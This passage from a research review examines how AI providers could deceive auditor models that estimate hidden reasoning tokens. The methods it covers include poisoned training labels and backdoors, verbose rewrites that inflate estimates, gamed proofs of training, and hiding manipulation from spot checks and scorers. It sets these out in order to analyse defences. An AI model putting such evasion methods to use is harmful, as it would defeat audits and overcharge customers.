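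TOKENPROV's auditor rejected all 1,600 manipulated bills in the main security test, in which the attacker could not alter handover records kept by others. It also rejected false evidence from a colluding broker and provider, because the agent's record contradicted it. But when the agent, broker and provider colluded on one consistent history, the auditor accepted it in all 500 trials. One company may fill all three roles if it sells both the agent and the model behind it. Customers would then have no independent handover records, and only evidence from the execution itself could expose a false count.

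### Valid proofs over the wrong data

A provider might prefer to train the auditor model itself, so that its reasoning traces never leave the company. The auditor would then need assurance about the training. In its original form, a proof of training shows that a committed model resulted from running a declared algorithm on a committed data set. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 15 minutes per training step for a fairly small image-recognition network, which makes the method impractical for large language models.

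Their own system is faster but proves less about the training, and its proof does not cover the training data at all. The provider commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the provider proves how well the model scores on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of PALACE's smaller versions, the proof of the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to generate and less than half a second to check.

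Neither kind of proof shows that the labels are accurate. If a record lists 1,800 tokens when the true count is 600, a proof of training can confirm only that the auditor model learned from that record as agreed. A proof of the model's score is informative only if the test records have true labels, which the auditor of a hidden-token service does not have.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a valid proof can badly mislead. In its example, an insurer has to prove that it trained its claims model correctly and that the model is accurate on an auditor's test records. The insurer wants to deny as many claims as possible, and it has seen the test records in advance. It adds them to its training data with the correct labels, along with slightly altered copies labelled as denials. Each record gets two copies per feature, so 1,000 test records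 with ten features each require 20,000 altered copies.

The insurer then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree gives the correct answer for the test records and denies almost every other case. Both proofs are valid because the insurer followed the training procedure and the model is accurate on those records.

In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model scored over 99 percent on the audit data but less than 30 percent on new data from the same population. They could also hide the manipulation from Welch's t-test, which compares averages, by adding more copies of the test records to the training data. Preliminary experiments suggest that variants of the attack work on neural networks too.

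Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They attribute the weakness to the scope of the proof rather than to the cryptography. The proof covers a fixed set of test records, while the auditor wants to know how the model will treat future cases. Their main remedy is to make the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data.

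Another of their attacks requires no knowledge of the test data. It targets training methods that limit how much a model can reveal about any one record. A provider can weaken this protection by including several copies of a person's record, and a proof of correct training will not detect the copies. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key, and that the provider could then prove that no key appears twice. They leave an efficient and secure version to future work.

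Independent signatures could also help an auditor of hidden reasoning tokens. If customers signed their prompts and the answers they received, the provider could not invent convenient requests for the auditor model's training set. However, customers cannot see the hidden reasoning, so their signatures would not support the provider's count of reasoning tokens.

### What a certified training set would need

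The table compares the safeguards by the claims they support. The entries for inference assume evidence that covers the whole execution of the model.

| Safeguard | Origin | Integrity | Accuracy | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | Shows who vouches for the record | Yes | No | No |
| Commitment or hash tree | No | Yes | No | No |
| Token meter in an enclave | No | Yes | For visible text only | No |
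| Attested or proved inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the provider selects the runs |
| TOKENPROV's handover records | Shows which provider accepted the call | Yes | No | Can reveal omitted calls |
| Proof of training | No | Fixes the data set | No | No |

A certified training set would have to combine several of these safeguards. Somebody other than the provider would choose the prompts, ideally from real customer requests. Each record would identify the model version and effort setting, with evidence that customers receive the same version and setting. The token count would come from attested or proved inference on the exact prompt, so that the provider could not add a hidden instruction to reason at length. The provider would not have sole control of the random seed, and a complete log of runs would show whether it had discarded shorter runs.

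Certified training data would prevent false labels but would not close the proxy gap, because the provider could still word its answers to raise the estimates. However, a provider that can certify the count for a training record can also certify it for a customer's request. The auditor could then compare the bill with the certified count instead of an estimate.

The main reason to keep an auditor model is that certifying records takes so much computing time. If certifying a record takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary request, certifying 15,000 records would take as long as 6 to 13.5 million ordinary requests. A service that handles billions of requests a day, the scale that Guo and colleagues have in mind, could do this once but could not certify every request. An auditor model trained on the certified records could check the rest with little computing time.

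Alternatively, the auditor could use the same computing time to certify live requests chosen at random. That would measure overcharging directly, and the provider would have no training data to poison. An auditor model could still help decide which bills to examine more closely. The model would be most useful to customers of services that offer no certified counts, but those services could not supply certified training data either.

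## How would independent sampling protect the auditor, and how much is needed?

If a provider offers no certified counts, the auditor has to find trustworthy records elsewhere. An independent sample is a set of records that someone other than the provider has chosen and labelled. The auditor can train its model on it or use it to check the provider's data, which usually takes far fewer records than training.

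### Where independent records could come from

Hoque and colleagues suggest three sources of training data outside the provider's control: the auditor's own records, public data sets and data from several providers. They also suggest that a trusted third party could re-run requests, which is easiest when the model's weights are public.

| Source | When it works well | Main weakness for hidden tokens |
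|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own records | People can label the records themselves | The auditor can collect prompts and answers but not token counts |
| Public data sets | The records come from the audited model | Other models reason at different lengths, and the provider can study the same data |
| Several providers | Their services should give the same results | Honest providers' models also differ |
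| Re-running an open-weight model | The service runs a published model | It does not work for closed models, and repeated runs differ in length |

The public DeepSeek-R1 traces that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments would be suitable for auditing a company that sells access to DeepSeek-R1, but not one that sells a different model.

Hoque and colleagues also mention "consensus" data on reasoning effort, but do not describe how to build it. One version might record how many tokens several models use on the same questions. An auditor could learn which questions are hard from these counts, but it would still need to know how wordy the audited model is.

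Re-running an open-weight model gives the auditor true counts for the re-runs but not for the customer's own run, because the model samples its words at random. The auditor therefore has to compare averages, using the same settings as the service. If repeated runs vary by 25 percent of their mean, the averages of 100 billed requests and 100 re-runs should differ by less than about 7 percent in 95 percent of honest cases.

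### A small trusted set beside a large untrusted one

An auditor with only a few verified records may still be able to learn from the provider's much larger data set. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a learner that has many untrusted records and a few verified ones. A share α of the untrusted records is genuine, but the learner does not know which. The rest can be anything, including records an attacker designed to mislead.

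The method first produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This works because false records that resemble the genuine ones can shift the result only slightly, while very different ones form a separate group. The method then uses the verified records to choose from the list, and the number of verified records needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

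For example, suppose that half the supplied records for one type of request list about 500 tokens and the other half about 1,500. The auditor cannot tell from the supplied data which half is genuine. If genuine counts for such requests vary little, a verified record of 540 tokens would show that the 500-token half is genuine.

The method is less accurate when the possible answers are less clearly separated. When the fraction of genuine records, α, is at most half, the guaranteed limit on the error of an estimated average is proportional to σ/√α, where σ is the standard deviation of the genuine records. The traces that Hoque and colleagues used had a standard deviation of about 655 tokens. If a quarter of the records were genuine, σ/√α would be about 1,309 tokens, which is more than the mean of 954 even before allowing for constant factors. The auditor would have to divide the records into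 groups of similar requests, with less variation in each, to learn anything useful.

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes the same weakness in earlier methods, where even the best candidate on the list could be far from the truth. It aims for more accurate lists and notes that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question.

All these methods require some of the untrusted records to be genuine. Charikar and colleagues point out that without this assumption, untrusted data cannot reduce the number of trusted records needed. A provider that supplies the whole data set can falsify every label, so the auditor needs evidence that a substantial share of the labels are true before using these methods.

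### Many sources, some of them dishonest

An auditor with several data sources can compare them. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that a learner can approach the best possible accuracy if fewer than half its sources are dishonest, even without knowing which ones. This holds even if the dishonest sources collude and know the honest sources' data, but the honest sources must all draw their records from the same distribution.

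The learner measures how far apart each pair of sources is by finding the model whose average error differs most between them. It keeps a source only if that source is close to at least half of the others, then trains on the sources it kept. Since honest sources are in the majority, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source. A dishonest source can therefore pass only if its data would do little harm.

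Suppose that two of ten sources are dishonest and each source supplies 1,000 records. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the guaranteed error is about

1/√8,000 + 0.2/√1,000 ≈ 0.018

The corresponding figure for a learner with only one source, known to be honest, would be 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. An honest participant can therefore gain from sharing data even when some of the others lie.

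The learner must keep the sources separate until it has compared them. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if it merges them first, two dishonest sources out of ten can sometimes cause an error rate above 3.1 percent, even when a perfect model exists and however much data each source supplies. Merging is also risky if a provider has planted a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data barely weakened backdoors.

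If a constant share of the sources are dishonest, adding more sources does not remove the error completely, so each source also has to supply more records. However, the minimum error that Konstantinov and colleagues proved is only 0.025 percent when a fifth of the sources are dishonest and each source supplies 100 records.

The requirement that honest sources share a distribution is much harder to meet in token audits. Records from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would differ even if all three were honest, so the comparison could reject an honest provider with an unusual model. Several companies that host the same open-weight model at the same settings would fit the theory better. Splitting one provider's data into ten files would not help, because the same company would control them all.

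### Checking a random sample of records

An auditor that can establish the true label of a few supplied records can use them as a spot check. If a share p of all records is false and the auditor checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all k checks miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, k has to be about 3/p when p is small. The table applies this to the attacks described earlier.

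| Share of false records | Checks needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percent | 1,197 | 250 altered records among 100,000 |
| 1 percent | 299 | |
| 1.6 percent | 186 | The PALACE backdoor, if the reported 5.2 percent refers only to short traces |
| 5 percent | 59 | |
| 5.2 percent | 57 | The PALACE backdoor, if the figure refers to all records |
| 10 percent | 29 | The PALACE test with false labels |

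The number of records the auditor needs to check depends on the share that are false, and hardly at all on the size of the data set. Spot checks are therefore efficient against widespread falsification but less useful against backdoors, which may need only a small number of altered records. If 299 checks find no false records, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records are false, but in a set of 100,000 that could still be several hundred.

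The auditor can make fewer checks if it guesses where the false records are. In the test with false labels, perhaps a third of the traces below 600 tokens were false, so 8 random checks in that range would have been enough. The provider has to commit to the data set before it learns which records the auditor will check.

A single false record does not prove fraud, because honest companies also make mistakes. The auditor should look at the direction of the errors. Ordinary mistakes might raise some counts and lower others, whereas a provider that wants to overcharge would mostly raise them.

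These calculations assume that the auditor can learn each record's true label. For a classifier of toxic prompts, people could read and label 299 records. For hidden reasoning, the auditor needs evidence from the computation itself, such as the proofs in *IMMACULATE*. At the speed of that prototype, 299 proofs would take as much time as about 120,000 to 270,000 ordinary requests. That is about a fiftieth of the time needed to certify 15,000 training records, but the provider would still have to keep the logs needed for a proof of every record.

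A spot check of individual records also fails if the provider selects genuine records that mislead. Suppose it ran every prompt four times and supplied the longest trace, correctly labeled. To detect this, the auditor has to obtain a new run of each prompt it checks and learn the run's true length. The supplied trace would be longer than the new one 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an honest provider. If the auditor checked 30 prompts and raised an alarm when at least 20 supplied traces were longer, it would catch this provider about 97 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one about 5 percent of the time.

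### Known-answer queries

The auditor can include questions whose answers it already knows, instead of verifying records after it receives them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calls these questions canaries. The auditor could get the answers by paying people to label the questions, or by querying the provider's public service as an ordinary customer. It then compares them with the provider's answers during the audit.

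Suppose that the provider alters m of the n answers in an audit, and that k of the questions are known-answer queries. The chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a known-answer query. If it recognises every such query, q is 0 and the checks are useless. If it recognises none, q is 1 and the formula is the same as for a spot check in which a share m/n of the records is false.

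A provider may need to alter very few answers. In a fairness audit with 200 people in each of two groups, each changed decision moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. To hide a disparity of one point, the provider only has to change 2 of the 400 decisions. With 20 perfectly hidden checks, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − 2/400)^20 ≈ 9.5 percent

If the provider recognised a fifth of the known-answer queries, the chance would fall to 7.7 percent. To reach a 95 percent chance with perfectly hidden checks, the auditor would have to know the answers to 311 of the 400 questions. With that many answers, it would already have most of the data it needs to measure the disparity itself.

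Known-answer queries work better for auditing decisions than for auditing hidden tokens. A customer who queries a lending model receives the actual decision, which the auditor can later compare with the official response. But a customer who queries a reasoning model receives a token count reported by the provider under audit, so repeating the query through the public service produces another unverified count.

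### Hiding the audit set inside a larger one

A provider that knows which queries belong to an audit can alter its answers to only those queries. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found, instead of screening all advertisements.

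Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol called R²esPIR to prevent this. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries, and the provider answers all of them. The auditor then looks up the answers to a random selection of the queries without revealing which it chose.

The lookup uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing which one. The provider first stores its answers in a table and commits to it. The auditor encrypts a list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table by this encrypted list and returns the result, which only the auditor can decrypt. One lookup took about 28 milliseconds for a 128-megabyte table and 3.6 seconds for an 8-gigabyte one.

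The provider cannot tell which answers will count, so it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. It also has to allow for chance, because a random selection may look less fair than the full set. Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a provider would alter to hide half of its model's disparity. They used candidate sets twice as large as the audit sets and assumed the provider would want an 80 percent chance of passing.

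| Data set and protected attribute | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit set | Caught with 20 checks (percent) | Caught with 50 checks (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 36.5 → 60.1 | 67.9 → 90.0 |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 8.6 → 16.6 | 20.2 → 36.4 |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 0.6 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 2.8 |

The detection rate roughly doubles but remains very low for the hate-speech data. The smaller group makes up only 8 percent of those records and the disparity is under one percentage point, so a few changes can hide it.

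These figures may overstate the improvement. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass, not the smallest number that would be enough. It also makes such a large allowance for chance that in all these cases the provider removes the entire disparity instead of half. This allowance, rather than the size of the candidate set, accounts for the doubling.

Under a normal approximation, sampling would move the measured disparity in the COMPAS example by only about 2 percentage points. The provider could then make about 94 changes, reducing its disparity from 16.4 to about 6.5 points, and have an 80 percent chance of passing. With 20 checks, the detection rate would be about 42 percent instead of 60 percent.

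Hiding which records the auditor selects would not protect an auditor model's training data as well as it protects test records. If the provider falsified 5 percent of a large candidate set, about 5 percent of a random selection from it would also be false. The model could learn a false rule from any sufficiently large selection, so the provider would not need to know which records the auditor chose. Hiding the selection helps with test records because the provider would otherwise correct the few that the auditor will check. The auditor still needs to know the true answers for those records to discover that the provider has lied.

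### Private prior knowledge

An auditor may have labelled records without knowing exactly how the provider's model should answer them. For example, it may know which people in a data set are employed, but even a model that hasn't been manipulated will make some mistakes when predicting employment. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) use such records to judge whether a platform's answers are plausible. The audit tests whether the answers are fair and whether their error rate on the auditor's records is below a threshold.

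The auditor has to keep the labels private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a platform that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always pass both tests by returning a set of answers that is both fair and plausible. At least one such set must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know that the platform was unfair before asking anything. Public data sets therefore have a serious weakness even when all their labels are correct, because the platform can see the labels too.

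Privacy does not guarantee that the auditor will detect manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. They altered only the answers the auditor would see, using four established techniques for making models fairer. The platform could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which in almost all cases was the whole disparity.

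They then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 records and based the threshold on the most accurate model they could train. When the task was to detect smiles in photographs, the disparity the platform could hide fell towards zero. In their other three tests, the platform could still hide some disparity however many records they used. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold. On harder tasks, the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and a dishonest platform can use that tolerance to hide altered answers.

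Reasoning length is hard to predict. Even with honest training data, more than a third of PALACE's estimates in mathematics fell outside the 33 percent margin. A private set of true counts would help the auditor detect large distortions in the supplied data, but the auditor would have to tolerate smaller ones on individual records. Averaging over many records would make smaller distortions easier to detect.

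### Letting the provider do most of the work

Evaluating a model often costs more than collecting inputs for it, for instance when experts have to judge every answer. Research on interactive proofs examines how much of this work an auditor can leave to a party it does not trust. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies claims about averages, such as a model's error rate or the share of its answers that are harmful.

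The amount of independent sampling needed depends on the tolerance gap g, the difference between the largest error in a claim that the auditor must accept and the smallest error that it must reject. If the auditor must accept a claimed rate that is off by up to 1 percentage point and reject one that is off by 6 points or more, g is 0.05.

In the simplest protocol, the auditor collects on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs, where g is the gap, and sends them to the provider. The provider evaluates them all and returns the results. The auditor checks that the average result matches the claim, then evaluates on the order of 1/g inputs itself, chosen at random from the same set. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of 0.05 requires roughly 400 inputs and 20 evaluations by the auditor, and a gap of 0.01 requires roughly 10,000 inputs and 100 evaluations.

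The first number follows from sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Couteau and colleagues proved that an auditor who can only collect random inputs generally needs this many samples, however much it interacts with the provider. The second number follows from the spot-check formula. To change an average of yes-or-no results by g, the provider has to falsify at least a share g of them, and about 3/g checks will find a falsified result with 95 percent probability. The auditor can therefore let the provider do the evaluations but can't trust it to choose the inputs.

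The auditor can reduce the number of inputs to order 1/g if a public program generates them from random numbers. The two sides can fix the random numbers after the model is final, for example from a lottery draw. The provider then runs the model on the inputs once, and any number of auditors can check the results. However, the audit then measures the model's behaviour on artificial inputs, which may differ from what customers send.

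The protocol also works when the two sides judge some answers differently, as people often do with questions of safety. The gap g must be more than twice the average disagreement, κ, and the number of evaluations needed depends on g − 2κ. With a gap of 0.10 and an average disagreement of 0.03, g − 2κ is 0.04. The auditor's evaluations rise from about 10 to about 63, and the provider's from about 100 to about 625, again apart from constant factors.

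This division of labour would suit token audits, because customers' requests are plentiful and establishing a true count is expensive. A provider might claim that almost none of its bills overstate the reasoning tokens by more than 10%. The auditor would choose the requests and demand proofs for a few dozen or a few hundred of them. It would still need a way to check those few. The guarantee also assumes that the provider does not change its model after learning which inputs the audit will use.

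A provider could also train the auditor model and prove that the model is accurate. In related work, *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows how a verifier with a few random labelled examples can check what an untrusted party has learned. For yes-or-no functions that depend on only k of their inputs, the verifier uses on the order of 2^k examples, however many other inputs there are. These results concern simple mathematical functions rather than language models, and the verifier's examples must be correctly labelled.

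A second informed party would reduce the auditor's work further. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a protocol in which two rivals, at least one of them honest, help a learner choose the more accurate of two models. The learner sends both rivals the same inputs and asks for the true labels. If they disagree, the learner checks one disputed label and then relies on the rival that was right. This takes only one query to the ground truth, whereas a comparable protocol with a single untrusted helper needs on the order of 1/η hidden labelled examples, where η is the allowed error.

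An auditor could use this method to choose between a model trained on the provider's data and one trained on independent data. But a competing AI company could not serve as the second party, because it does not know how many tokens the audited service generated. The second party would have to observe the service, as a cloud company that hosts the model might. The auditor would still need to verify the disputed count.

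### What independent training data leave open

Even if the auditor model is trained on independent data, the provider still writes the answers it reads. Hoque and colleagues tested how much this matters on the official version of PALACE, which they had not poisoned, by using another language model, Qwen3-14B, to rewrite answers in eight styles without changing their meaning. The long version produced the highest estimate for 58.0 percent of prompts, the slightly more detailed "verbose" version for 19.5 percent, and the original answer for only 3.0 percent. On average, long rewrites raised the estimate by 30.30 percent and verbose ones by 16.62 percent.

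For a request with 500 hidden tokens, raising a correct estimate by 30.30 percent brings it to about 652. With a flagging threshold of 33 percent, the provider could then report about 866 tokens instead of 665. Poisoning the labels raised this limit to 922, so rewriting the answers has much of the same effect without requiring access to the training data. The provider can also charge for the additional visible text.

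An auditor can remove meaningless words from the end of an answer before estimating its reasoning length. This would stop the simplest manipulation, in which Hoque and colleagues added a single token such as "boxed" or "nil", but it would not stop a fluent, longer answer. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a more robust model might be less sensitive to style, but it would still estimate reasoning length from text the provider controls.

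The auditor can also make it harder for the provider to test manipulations in advance. *CoIn*, which checks whether blocks of a submitted reasoning trace fit the answer, lets the auditor choose the scoring model after the provider commits to the trace. Hoque and colleagues built six versions of the scorer by combining three ways of representing text with two ways of generating fake training examples. They trained a small language model to write blocks that would satisfy one version, then tested 100 of its blocks on all six.

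The scorer version it had trained against passed 73 percent of the blocks. The other five passed 28, 5, 5, 2 and 0 percent. The scorer that passed 28 percent used a different representation of text but the same method of generating fake examples. A scorer with the same representation but the other method passed only 5 percent. An auditor would therefore gain more from varying the scorers' training data than from changing only the underlying model.

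A provider could try to satisfy several scorers at once. When Hoque and colleagues trained block-writing models against four or six scorers, none of the 100 blocks they tested from each model passed any scorer. Producing one training example took 26.7 minutes with four scorers and 62.4 minutes with six. A provider with more computing power might still succeed. Choosing the scorer late also does little against copied blocks, since any scorer gives an exact copy of a genuine block the same score as the original.

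An auditor using PALACE could train several models on different independent records and choose one after the provider has returned its answer and bill. Choosing among models trained on the same poisoned data would add little protection, because they would probably all learn the same false rule. Long answers would remain a problem even with independent data, because PALACE uses answer length in its estimates. Several honestly trained models could therefore all give higher estimates when the provider writes more.

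## How far do real audits depend on the provider's data, and what do the rules require?

Researchers built every poisoned auditor model described so far, playing the dishonest provider. Godinot and colleagues list several real audits that had problems, none involving a poisoned auditor model. During a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice. In other audits, companies delayed access to data, withheld it, or supplied data that contained errors or did not match what users saw.

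This is only weak evidence that poisoning has never happened, because a successful attack would make the auditor's estimates agree with the provider's reports. Token auditors are also new; Wang and colleagues proposed PALACE only in 2025.

Company data can mislead outsiders even without a trained auditor model. Facebook gave researchers incomplete data, apparently by mistake, and its parent company, Meta, cleaned up the search results that Japanese regulators were checking.

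### Facebook's data for misinformation researchers

Facebook shared data with academics through the research consortium Social Science One. The data set covers web links that users shared publicly at least 100 times. For each link, it lists figures such as views, clicks and shares, broken down by users' country, age, gender and political leaning. Researchers had used the data for two years in numerous studies of false and misleading information, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

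The US figures left out everyone whose political leaning Facebook could not detect, about half of its US users. Engadget reported that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error by comparing the data with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published in August 2021. As in the chess case, an outsider noticed the problem because two of the company's own publications contradicted each other.

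Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in an addendum to their research note *Examining Potential Bias in Large-Scale Censored Data*. They compared Facebook's figures with a representative sample from the audience-measurement company Nielsen. The table shows the share of clicks on Facebook that went to fake news in December 2018.

| Data | Fake news, percent of clicks |
|---|---|
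| Nielsen, all links | 2.5 |
| Nielsen, only links in Facebook's data set | 7 |
| Facebook's original data | 10 |
| Facebook's corrected data | 7 |

Most of the difference between 2.5 and 10 percent came from a rule, known to researchers, that only links with at least 100 public shares were included. People who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly, so the rule favoured such links. The remaining 3 percentage points came from the missing users, whose absence nobody outside Facebook knew about.

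Allen and colleagues had already seen that 3-point gap against the independent sample in their original analysis, published in July 2021. They could not identify the cause, because some other difference between the data sets, such as the mix of mobile and desktop use, might have explained it. The gap disappeared once Facebook corrected its data.

Nobody has shown that Facebook left out the users on purpose. The company blamed a technical error, and Allen and colleagues call it accidental. The omission also made Facebook look worse, because the missing users clicked on fake news less often than the others. An auditor model trained on the original data would still have learned to overestimate the share of fake news.

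### Meta and the Japanese regulators

Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators used it as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8 percent.

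Meta's staff repeatedly searched for the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scams, and deleted ads that appeared fraudulent from the library and the platforms. Within a few months, they reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Reuters did not establish that the clean-up was the reason.

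Deleting the advertisements presumably protected some users, but the searches were no longer a fair sample, because they didn't show how common scams were among advertisements the regulators' keywords missed. Meta later compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries.

Reuters learned of this from internal documents, whereas Giglietto had found Facebook's error by comparing published figures. The documents also provide much stronger evidence of intent. Meta's staff wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", according to the article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesperson denied that the practice was misleading, saying the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library.

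Meta changed the evidence that regulators saw, but the regulators interpreted it themselves. A provider that poisons an auditor model changes how evidence is interpreted, so even accurate evidence about a customer's request can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### European rules on audit evidence

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) explain in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that under Article 43, either the provider or an outside organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does it.

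Where a notified body is involved, Annex VII of the Act lets it obtain full access to the system's training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. The body can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model only if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

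These powers would let a notified body check a provider's claims against evidence the body had produced itself. However, they apply to the data used to develop the audited system, and the Annex sets no conditions for data used to train the assessor's own tools. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it does not require later changes to the logs to be detectable.

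Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Billing for AI services is not a listed high-risk use, so even then the Act would not require an audit of hidden reasoning tokens.

The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). The company hires the auditor but cannot use the same one for more than ten years in a row. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions.

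A supplementary regulation requires the auditor to gather relevant and reliable evidence and to choose representative samples. A representative sample of a platform's records can still mislead if the records are incomplete. An auditor who drew a random sample from Facebook's original data set would have missed the same half of US users. To notice the gap, the auditor would have had to compare the data set with something outside it, as Giglietto did.

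### Information produced by the audited company

Financial auditors have long faced this problem, because most of the figures they check begin as the company's own records. International Standard on Auditing 500 requires an auditor who uses such information to decide whether it is reliable enough for the purpose and, where necessary, to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. The corresponding US standard, AS 1105, requires the auditor to test accuracy and completeness directly, or to test the company's controls over them.

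Accuracy and completeness requirements would be useful for an auditor model's training data. The first would rule out false labels, and the second would rule out a data set that contains only the longest of several runs. Wang and colleagues require the provider's own models to generate all the supplied data, but meeting that condition would satisfy neither requirement.

AS 1105 also treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from the company alone. To check a cash balance, for example, an auditor can write directly to the company's bank. An auditor of hidden tokens usually has no such source, unless a separate cloud company hosts the model and can observe how much text it generates.

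Accounting rules offer less guidance on the auditor's own software. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the six largest UK audit firms. The review found that none of the six formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, and only one had any indicators for this.

Rules written for AI audits mostly address who the auditor is. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, requires certification bodies to be impartial but has no rules on whether their evidence could have been altered. New York City's law on hiring software, enforced since 2023, defines an independent auditor only by its interests and relationships. Under such rules, an auditor with no financial ties to a provider could count as independent even if it used a model trained entirely on that provider's data.

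### Assurance levels

Several proposals from 2026 would make AI audits more demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for safety and security audits of companies with the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | Deliberate deception | Estimated cost |
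|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the system's interface, company statements | Cannot detect it | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, interviews, samples of logs and training data | Misses sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | Detects most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
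| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Designed to detect it | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet technically possible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

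At level 1, auditors mostly trust the company's statements, much as PALACE trusts the provider's labels. At level 2, they could compare some of the labels with the provider's logs, but would still assume that the sample was representative and that the company was not actively deceiving anyone. A provider that poisons its data violates that assumption, so the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the near future would give little protection against a careful attack.

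One proposal, which cites financial auditing standards as a precedent, is that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would help against a provider that supplies no records, but a dishonest provider could supply false records and appear to cooperate.

The descriptions of the four levels often mention the audited company's training data, but they set no requirements for data used to train an auditor's tools. The closest provisions are at level 4, where specialists try to defeat the verification methods and several teams work with no shared dependencies. Two teams that trained their models on the same supplied records would not meet the requirement for no shared dependencies.

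### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The first is the principal, or whoever controls the auditor. The second is the substrate, which is the technology an AI system depends on, including its base model, fine-tuning data, tools and hosting. The third is whether the audited company could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
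|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | Same model, tools and hosting | The audited system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the company | Different model version, some shared technology | Logs the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the company | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness to expose later changes |
| 3 | An auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, independent source of data | Records produced in a verified computation |

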